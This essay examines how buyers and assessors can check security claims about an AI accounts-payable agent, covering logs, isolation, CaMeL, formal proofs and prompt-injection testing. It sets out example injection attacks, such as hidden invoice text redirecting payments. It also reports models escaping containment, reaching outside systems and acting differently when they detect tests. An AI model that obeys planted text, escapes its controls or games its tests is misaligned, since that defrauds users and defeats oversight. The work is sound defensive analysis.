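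The most important limitation is that a perfect log can describe an insecure agent. Suppose the agent reads a fraudulent invoice, obtains a valid approval and pays the attacker $48,000. Every field in the log is correct, every signature verifies, and the attestation confirms that release 4.2 was running. The company has good evidence of how it lost the money, but the agent was still insecure. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar point about audits, warning that high grades on a badly designed audit produce "only well-attested irrelevance".

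Verifiable records therefore support some of the vendor's claims better than others. They are the natural evidence for the claim that the agent "logs every action". They can also show that the agent paid no unapproved account last year, but they can't show that it will be unable to do so in the future. They provide very little evidence that it resists prompt injection, because a clean history may only mean that no competent attacker has tried. Somebody also has to read the records, as Anthropic's delay over the false police tip showed.

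### What agent products and standards use today

Few agent products seem to offer this kind of evidence. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, which developers use to build and run agents. They found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log designed so that entries could only be added, one of them with a checksum, and the other 13 had nothing similar. A second AI model from another company also found no framework that qualified.

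Some tools are beginning to appear. Dapr, a platform for running distributed applications, added tamper detection for workflow histories in June 2026, but Dai and colleagues note that the feature is off by default. *Agent Flight Recorder* cites several small projects, including ProofTrail, which offers "tamper-proof receipts for AI agents". "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since these methods reveal changes without preventing them.

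Standards are moving faster than products. AIUC-1 still treats tamper-evident logs as supplemental, but the IETF draft makes them mandatory for any system that follows it. The draft began as a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which an IETF working group adopted and replaced with its own version in September. The draft is still in progress and creates no legal duty. NIST is also working on how to identify agents, most recently in a blog post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

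Two AI logging standards were nearly complete in September, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the Act doesn't require them to be tamper-evident.

A vendor can reach grade 2 for its payment records without waiting for any of these standards. It needs to sign the records, build the tree and send each customer a 32-byte root every evening.

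## Whether isolation can be checked from outside

Isolation can stop the accounts-payable agent from paying a fraudster because it limits what the agent can reach or do, whatever its model outputs. A log can only show that the payment was made.

Isolation is also easier to demonstrate to an outsider than good judgement. Whether an agent can pay an account outside an approved list depends on ordinary code and settings. The payment service may need only a few lines of code to look up each account and refuse the payment if the account is missing. An assessor can read those lines, check that every payment has to pass through them and find out who can edit the list. The assessor cannot check in the same way that an invoice will never fool the agent. That depends on the billions of numbers in a learned model, and nobody can read them to work out which invoices would mislead it.

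Isolation is also easier to test than the agent's judgement. To test judgement, an assessor has to write persuasive emails, and even if they all fail, a better writer might succeed. To test isolation, the assessor can replace the model with a script that makes the forbidden request every time. If the payment service rejects the script's request, it should also reject the same request from a fooled model with the same access.

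### Four layers around the agent

The agent needs to reach only a mailbox, the order database, the payment service and the company that runs its model. A vendor can enforce this with several layers, and an assessor can try to break the rules of each one from inside:

| Layer | Declared setting | Forbidden action to attempt | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed execution | Each attachment opens in a new environment that can't see other files | Read another customer's invoice | Undiscovered flaws in the sandbox software |
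| Restricted network access | Four permitted destinations | Contact a server that the assessor owns | Data that leaves through a permitted destination, such as email |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | A token that opens one mailbox and expires after ten minutes | Use the token on another mailbox, or after it expires | Misuse of the right mailbox within the ten minutes |
| Approval outside the model | The payment service pays nothing until a named employee approves | Release a payment without approval, or change the account afterwards | An employee who approves a convincing fraud |

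AIUC-1 treats sandboxing as supplemental, but this agent opens attachments from strangers. If the software that reads those attachments has a flaw that lets a malicious file take control of it, a sandbox would limit the damage.

Before testing anything, the assessor should inspect the design for ways around its controls. An approval step provides little protection if the agent's own login can approve payments, or if an older version of the payment service still accepts requests without approval. The assessor has to look for every path to the bank, because a check on one path doesn't stop the agent from using another.

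Trying forbidden payments on the live system could move real money, so the assessor will probably test a copy. The result applies to the live system only if it has the same settings as the copy. The vendor can list its settings in an annex to the claim, and the assessor can compare that list with the settings on the live servers. Ideally, the assessor would read the live settings through a read-only login to the vendor's cloud account, because the vendor could edit an exported file. Remote attestation can add evidence about which software is running. The comparison covers only the moment it is made. An engineer may open an extra network connection for a repair the next day and forget to close it.

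Assessors can also plant decoy credentials, such as a realistic password left in a file the agent has no reason to open, and set the login service to raise an alarm if anyone uses them. An alarm would show that something had read the file and used the password. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because the agent may never have opened the file, or may have read the password without using it. Assessors should therefore also use the decoy themselves and time how long the vendor's staff take to respond.

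The finance director can run some of these layers without the vendor's help. Many banks let a business restrict payments to a list of approved accounts and require a second employee to approve additions. If the agent has no login that can change the bank's list, the director can test the restriction by attempting a $1 payment to an unlisted account. This control would work even if the vendor had misdescribed everything on its own servers. It wouldn't protect the supplier list or stop an overpayment to a genuine supplier.

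### Keeping suppliers' text away from decisions

Even with all four layers, a fooled agent can still misuse the access it legitimately has. A fifth layer tries to stop text from outsiders from choosing the agent's actions in the first place. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It uses two models and an ordinary program, called the interpreter, that controls the tools. For the accounts-payable agent, it would work like this:

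1. An employee asks the agent to pay this week's invoices. The *privileged* model, which sees this request but no supplier's email, writes a plan as a short program: fetch the emails, extract the invoice details, find each purchase order and queue the payments.
2. The interpreter runs the plan. When it needs details from an email, it sends the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and returns only values in a fixed form, such as an invoice number and an amount.
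3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Any value computed from an untrusted one is also untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, a written policy examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay a new account. Only the quarantined model receives this text, so it can't add a step to the plan. The text can make that model return the attacker's account number, but the number will be labeled untrusted, and the policy can block the payment.

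Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write such a policy as a formula:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path through the plan", and "tainted" means that the value may come from an untrusted source. The agent therefore must not send money if an untrusted source could have supplied the recipient or the amount.

An accounts-payable agent under this rule might never pay anything, since it takes its amounts from suppliers' invoices. The agent's vendor could have it take the amount from the purchase order and the account from the approved list. But the agent looks up the order using an invoice number that came from an email, so the values retrieved would still carry the label. The policy would need an exception for values from the company's own records. An assessor should read the exceptions most carefully, because they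 determine what an attacker can still do. With this exception, a fraudulent email might cause the company to pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, with or without planted attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this drop as comparatively modest and says that CaMeL was substantially more secure than defences that filter the agent's tools or mark untrusted text in the prompt. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a rival way to authorise tool calls, found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences.

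The drop in completed tasks can be larger in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49. In 22 tasks, neither CaMeL nor their own extension of it did what the user wanted, usually because the model had written a poor plan. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan as a security violation.

The banking tasks are closest to accounts payable, and CaMeL completed only 6 of the 16. Both systems blocked another 6. The comparison included no undefended agent, so these figures don't show how many tasks failed because of the defence. A stronger model should write better plans, but it can't help much if the task is to pay whatever account a document names and the policy forbids that. The vendor would have to change the task, add a human approval step or loosen the policy.

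An assessor can test this design by replacing the quarantined model with a script that returns the attacker's choice of every value, then checking whether any forbidden calls get through. The assessor doesn't need to write attack emails, because the script represents the worst case for any text the quarantined model handles. The test doesn't cover text that the designers wrongly labelled as trusted. For example, the order database may seem trustworthy because the company owns it, but suppliers may have typed some of its contents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to systems with several agents and considers an attack planted in a database that passes from one agent to another.

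### Checking a plan before it runs

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It turns the plan into a diagram of every possible sequence of steps, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan.

This allows rules about order, such as "get approval before taking a drastic step", which CaMeL can't easily express because it judges each tool call separately. The researchers tested seven such rules in a simulated security team, with one unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed most of the plans so that CaMeL couldn't catch them, so the score shows what the extension adds rather than how often agents write such plans.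 CaMeLoT could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts known only once the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check them.

Model checking appeals to assessors because the rules are short and the results are repeatable, but somebody has to choose the right rule. The approval rule in the experiment requires only that the plan request approval before isolating a computer from the network. The experiment's example of a safe plan requests approval and then isolates the computer without examining the reply. That is fine if the approval tool halts the plan after a refusal. Otherwise, the agent could isolate the computer despite being refused, and the model checker would still accept the plan.

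### Proofs about the code

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every input the proof covers. A test of the approved-account check might try 1,000 accounts, while a proof could cover every possible account number. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so an assessor can rerun the checker without trusting the person or software that wrote the proof.

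The classic example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access). In 2009, its developers proved that its C code met its specification. That proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions), the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. Later work checked the compiled code for some processors. A sandbox built on seL4 would still need correct settings, because the kernel will let an agent open the payment files if an engineer has given the agent access.

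Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, more than most vendors would put into a whole product. AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which programmers build into their own software.

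Many libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many odd inputs to try to make it crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project converted these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB could crash the test program with a memory error. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, so they are checked by software rather than read by people. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat that could make it write outside its allotted memory.

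This matters for accounts payable because many electronic invoices use XML, the format libexpat reads. A proof about the library is evidence that a malformed invoice can't take over the software that opens it, which is one of the attacks the sandbox is meant to contain.

The assumptions still limit what the vendor can claim. The proofs apply to compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler as the original seL4 proof did. But the code was compiled for RISC-V processors, and most cloud servers use other kinds. The proofs are also for single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, and a vendor's product may use the same library differently. Even a library that never crashes can pass a fraudulent account number to the agent.

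In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they benefit if that skill stays scarce, but the accounts-payable example supports their argument. A proof that the payment service pays only approved accounts would remain correct even if the agent could edit the approved list, so the specification must also require that the agent cannot edit it.

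Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", because people use it to mean very different things. An assessor should therefore state in plain words what property was proved, list the assumptions, rerun the checker and confirm that the vendor's servers run the code the proof describes. The last step is easy to forget if the vendor keeps the proof separate from where it builds the product.

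### OpenAI's containment failure

Proofs cover small components, but most isolation depends on many components and settings that engineers keep changing. Even a well-funded company can get one wrong soon after a thorough repair.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its research systems. SecurityWeek reported that the company had redrawn its network boundaries so that one compromised task couldn't by itself open a way to the internet.

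Thirty-three days later, on 20 September, a research model with no permission to use the internet sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The August claim may still have been literally true if the model used a connection that was already open and compromised nothing. An assessor who tested only for break-ins could therefore have passed the system. It is better to test whether anything inside the system can reach anything outside it by any route.

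OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others. There may have been problems beyond the chatbot questions. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

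The fullest timeline comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on a statement that OpenAI published in November. Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The task didn't stop until two and a half hours after the behaviour began or was detected (the report doesn't make clear which). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the automatic stop had also failed.

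Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers' ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. The July incident fits this argument. OpenAI was treating trouble in an internal service as a security incident by 5 July, but Kahn dates OpenAI's discovery of the attack on Hugging Face to 20 July. In September, detection was fairly quick, but stopping the agent was slow. An assessor therefore needs to time both detection and stopping. If the accounts-payable agent queued one payment a minute, a delay of two and a half hours would allow another 150 payments.

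OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to include a stop function. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually attack the isolation. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, presents these measures as defence in depth, meaning several layers that should each limit the harm if another fails.

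Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 1-in-100 chance of containing a gap, and the gaps are unrelated, the chance that all three have one is one in a million. If the gaps all come from one shared setting, the chance is still 1 in 100. After the September failure, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers. An assessor can test for independence by switching off one layer in a copy of the system and checking whether the others still block a forbidden request.

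These are OpenAI's accounts of its own controls, and a customer can't test them. They also describe research systems, which OpenAI can cut off from the internet entirely. The accounts-payable agent has to reach a real mailbox and payment service, so its vendor can't rely on isolation to the same extent. OpenAI faces the same problem when its staff start using a new model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training and monitoring.

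While training was still paused, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, an organised argument about risk that links each claim to evidence, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for AI. The accounts-payable vendor has a much smaller task. It could list each permitted destination, credential and approval rule with the date and result of the last attempt to break it, so that a buyer could see which limits nobody had tested since the previous release.

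### The US key practices

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and says the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. It recommends most of the layers in the table, including minimal access, infrastructure that is discarded after one use, and a strict list of network destinations behind a monitored gateway. It advises developers to design these controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations".

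The guidance recommends that developers have both people and AI systems attack a control before using it. AI attackers should be used only where they couldn't harm critical systems if they strayed outside the test, which is a sensible condition given what happened in AISI's July test. After an incident, the guidance says developers should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, as OpenAI said it would in September. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, and running drills of detection, response and recovery.

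The accounts-payable vendor could adopt both rounds of checking, but the guidance's definition of an incident leaves out the finance director's main worry. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that nobody, including an attacker, instructed it to take. If the agent decides on its own to edit a purchase order so that an invoice matches, bypassing a payment control, that could count. If hidden text in an invoice leads it to pay a fraudster, the agencies treat the payment as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. A vendor could therefore truthfully report no control incidents in a year when prompt injection had cost its customers money.

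## Whether testing can show that an agent resists attack

A script can test whether the payment service refuses unlisted accounts, but an assessor testing the claim that the agent "resists prompt injection" has to write hostile emails and see what the agent does. AIUC-1 requires such tests every quarter, but two assessors could both follow that rule and produce evidence of very different quality.

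### How to run the test

The most detailed public method comes from the antivirus industry. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and the laboratories that test their products, circulated a draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) in June. AMTSO's *Documents* page lists the guidelines as adopted on 2 September. They cover products that protect agents, such as a filter that inspects incoming email, but not a model's own resistance to attack. Most of the draft's method also applies to testing a whole agent.

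Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a fraudulent invoice can redirect a payment. The draft tells testers to confirm first that the attack works with the protection off. If the invoice doesn't fool the unprotected agent, the attack doesn't count for or against the product. Preferably, testers repeat this check after the test, in case the model or a tool has changed.

Counting only the attacks that fool an unprotected agent prevents a common way of overstating a product's security. Suppose two of 1,000 hostile emails succeed against the product. If 900 of the 1,000 wouldn't fool even an unprotected agent, the success rate is 2% (two of the remaining 100) rather than 0.2%.

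An assessor can switch off an agent's filters but not its model. The nearest equivalent to removing the model is to switch off the filters and payment checks and try each email on a weaker model with the same tools. The assessor should also replace the model with a script that carries out the email's instructions, to confirm that the attachment opens and the payment tool accepts the request.

Next, the assessor runs the full chain of actions. The email arrives in a test mailbox, the agent opens the attachment, looks up the order and queues the payment, and the assessor checks the queue. Testing only the model's reply to the email would miss attacks whose steps look harmless on their own. For example, one message might ask the agent to update a supplier's email address, and a second, sent from the new address, might ask it to change the supplier's bank account. All the accounts and records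 should be fake.

The assessor then resets everything before the next attempt, including the agent's memory, its files and the supplier list. Otherwise, an agent that saved a fraudster's account as "verified" in one run might pay it in the next, and the assessor would attribute the payment to the wrong email. To test an attack that plants something in memory for later use, the assessor instead keeps the memory between runs and says so in the report.

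Finally, the assessor repeats each attack and reports the whole distribution of results, because the same email can fail once and work the next time. Suppose the assessor sends 60 emails 50 times each, and 55 never work, four work once, and one works 46 times. The average success rate is 50 in 3,000, or 1.7%, but a fraudster who finds the last email will succeed 92% of the time.

### What counts as a success

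An attack can fail for several reasons, and AMTSO wants testers to count them separately. The main change for a whole agent is in how to treat the model's own refusal:

| Outcome | What happens to the fraudulent invoice | In a test of a protective product | In a test of the whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented | A control blocks the payment | Counts for the product | Counts for the agent, credited to that control |
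| Detected but not prevented | An alert goes out, but the payment does too | Counted separately from prevention | A failure, with the alert noted |
| Model refusal | The model refuses the instruction and no control acts | No credit | Counts for the agent, credited to the model |
| Model recognition | The model remarks that the email looks odd, then pays | No credit | A failure |
| Missed | The payment goes out without an alert | A failure | A failure |
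| Inconclusive | The logs conflict or the test system breaks | Reported separately | Reported separately |

A buyer of the accounts-payable agent gets the model as part of the product, so a refusal by the model protects the buyer as much as a block by the account check. But the assessor should record which one stopped each attack. If the model stopped 990 attacks and the account check stopped ten, the agent's safety depends mostly on the model, which the vendor may replace next month.

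The draft also counts a request for human approval as prevention, which overstates the protection when the invoice may fool the employee too. However, testers would report automatic blocks and human approvals separately, and describe whether the approval request gives the user enough information to decide.

An agent that refuses every invoice would resist every attack, so the assessor has to measure false alarms too. The genuine emails in the test should include some that look suspicious, such as a real supplier announcing a real change of bank. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 20 are fraudulent. A filter that catches 18 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine invoices will produce about 118 alerts, about 100 of them false. After a few months, staff may approve flagged invoices without reading them.

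### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers send 300 different hostile emails and none of them works. If the true success rate were 1%, they would see a result this good only 4.9% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, after *n* independent attempts without a success, the upper limit *p* solves

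(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives roughly 3 divided by *n*.

A 1% limit on the attack success rate is not very reassuring. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, and the attacker can spread them over 100 of the vendor's customers so that no customer sees more than one.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If the agent flags none of 300 genuine invoices, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms a month for the company above.

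Lower limits need more attempts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.2%, the testers would need about 1,500 attempts without a success. The vendor's claim passes if testers succeed in no more than 2 of 1,000 attempts, which is a weaker test even though 2 in 1,000 is also 0.2%. An agent with a true rate of 0.6% would still pass about 6% of the time. The test can also be unfair to the vendor, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 0.2% would fail about a third of the time.

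The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If testers write 30 emails and send each one ten times, they have made 300 attempts but may have learned little more than if they had sent each email once. In the worst case, where each email either always works or never does, the upper limit is 9.5% rather than 1%.

An attack's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, failed in a coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have reached 98% after only 20. Attacks must therefore have almost always failed on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others.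 A single average for the whole agent hides this difference, so assessors should report results for each task. They should also not use a good result on one kind of task to support a claim about another.

### Attackers who adapt

The upper limit of 1% holds only if future attacks resemble the 300 emails in the test. A fraudster has no reason to send typical emails and will look for one that works.

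Suppose one wording of a malicious email in every 1,000 fools the agent every time. Testers who try 300 wordings at random have a 74% chance of finding none that work (0.999^300). A fraudster who buys a subscription to the same agent can try thousands of wordings in private, then send one that works to every other customer. Testers can therefore correctly estimate how often an average email works and still underestimate the risk from a fraudster who picks the most effective one.

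In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get round a model's rules). For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested the defences on fixed collections of known attacks, or with automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

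The researchers instead designed attacks for each defence. In their automated attacks, a program wrote an attack, measured how well it worked and used the result to write better ones. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. The success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% against a defence that trains the model to ignore planted instructions. It rose from as little as 1% to over 95% against two others, which add wording to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task.

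Filters did little better. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of tasks, while the human testers together succeeded on all of them. Comparing one program with hundreds of people is slightly uneven, but the result suggests that an assessor who relies only on automated attacks will miss some that people would find.

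The study doesn't show that a fraudster could easily do the same. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and against some filters their program had access to the filter's confidence score. They were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. But secrecy seems to give limited protection. One defence runs the agent twice and compares its actions. Attacks by a program that had no information about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, rising to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. An assessor should therefore ask the vendor for a full description of its defences before the test, and should distrust a result that depends on withholding that description from the testers.

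All 12 defences rely on a model, or a filter built from one, to resist or detect hostile text. The results don't apply in the same way to a payment service that checks every account against a fixed list, so isolation gives the stronger guarantee.

### A public competition

Competitions let an assessor test an agent against attacks devised by hundreds of outsiders. Gray Swan, a company that makes attack-testing tools, ran the largest recent competition on planted instructions with several AI developers and the British and American government testing institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model.

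The participants' success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, so the participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

These rates are hard to apply to a real product because the participants could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A fraudster emailing a company's accounts department would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

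In another way, though, the figures are too low for a buyer's purposes, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those didn't count, mainly because its reply revealed some sign of what it had done. Concealment matters because staff may read only the agent's summary. But if the accounts-payable agent sends $48,000 to a fraudster and then mentions it, the money is still gone. An assessor has to define success before the test and should report harmful actions and hidden harmful actions separately.

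The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Many failed the second time, even against the model they had originally worked against. Against the more resistant Claude and GPT models, a successful attack worked again at least half the time. A tester who tries each attack only once could easily miss one that often works.

In the reruns, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak agents will therefore make a strong agent look safer than it is. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so a fraudster may not need to design a new attack for each product.

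*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. When the organisers tried a selection of the attacks, a single attempt made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

### Results for newer models

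Models have become much harder to fool with known attacks. Gray Swan turned its 2026 competitions into a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in September, the model had a 1.0% chance of being fooled at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra on a nearly identical set, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

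Astra did even better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting 99.79% of indirect attacks. But that test uses GPT-Red, the automated attacking system that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the external attacks are probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attack.

Anthropic also commissioned tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test tasks themselves. The attacker got 200 attempts at each coding or computer-use task. Anthropic ran a separate browser test itself, with ten attempts at each task and attacks that professional testers had first developed against an older model. The results for Fable 5.1 varied enormously:

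| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards | Tasks with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser (Anthropic's own test) | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

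On the benchmark's coding tasks, 15 known attacks had only a 0.3% chance of producing a success. The stronger attacker, tested on different coding tasks, succeeded in more than half of its individual attempts. Anthropic calls this attacker highly permissive because it had practised on the same 40 tasks, an advantage real attackers rarely have. But if a vendor published only the benchmark score, buyers would not learn how often the stronger attacker succeeded.

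The extra safeguards in the coding tests are filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the number of tasks where at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The attacker needed more attempts but still succeeded on almost every task. Such a filter is therefore much more useful to a buyer who can spot and block a persistent attacker.

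The coding results also depended on which model answered. When a request looks like dangerous hacking, Anthropic's software can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only through the older model, and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An assessor who didn't record which model handled each request would have wrongly attributed these successes to Fable 5.1, although customers are exposed to both models.

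Assessors can also be wrong about which settings they tested. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled as tests without "thinking" (written reasoning before an answer) had used it, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic had already published those results. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1, so the figures above no longer describe the company's latest model.

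### Models that recognise a test

All these results apply to an agent's real work only if the agent behaves the same way there as it does in a test. A model may detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the supplier is called "Acme Test Ltd" or every third email contains an attack, and act more cautiously.

Even a limited ability to recognise tests could ruin the results. Suppose the accounts-payable agent recognises 90% of the testers' emails as tests and ignores the instructions in them, but falls for 2% of the emails it takes to be real. In 1,000 attempts, the testers would expect two successes, just few enough for the agent to pass. Fraudsters would succeed ten times as often.

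OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. In the more serious form, *oversight gaming*, the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is meant to show. OpenAI measures metagaming by reading the model's written reasoning, so it misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, and found signs that the model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

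Two of OpenAI's measurements show why an assessor shouldn't rely on artificial tests alone. In the first, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In the second, OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, which is a large improvement, but it still received many.

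This doesn't prove that Astra recognised the planted shortcut as a test. The two measurements covered different tasks and different kinds of misbehaviour, and Astra may simply have learned not to take that kind of shortcut. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show the model is reliable elsewhere. The same doubt applies to AISI's follow-up to its July test, in which newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5.

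An assessor can make the agent less likely to recognise a test by copying a real customer's mailbox, with the names changed, and hiding a few attacks among thousands of ordinary invoices. The assessor can also run matched pairs of emails, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the agent pays the fraudster more often when the signs are absent, the ordinary test results are too favourable. If there is no difference, the assessor has some reassurance, but the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

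### What a pass or a fail lets an assessor say

A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If one hostile email makes the agent queue a payment to the attacker's account, the assessor can say that the agent, in that configuration, does not always resist the attack. The assessor should check the payment queue directly rather than ask another AI model to judge the outcome, because Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can also be fooled. If the email doesn't work on a second try, the assessor should report both results, since the second doesn't invalidate the first.

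A single failed test doesn't show how often fraudsters would succeed. It also doesn't show that the agent is less secure than a competitor's, which may have faced weaker testers.

When an agent passes a test, the assessor can say that the particular people who tested it failed to break it with the knowledge and time they had. As Nasr and colleagues write, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If the attacks were a random sample from a defined collection, the assessor can also give an upper limit on the success rate of attacks in that collection, but that limit doesn't apply to attackers who write their own emails.

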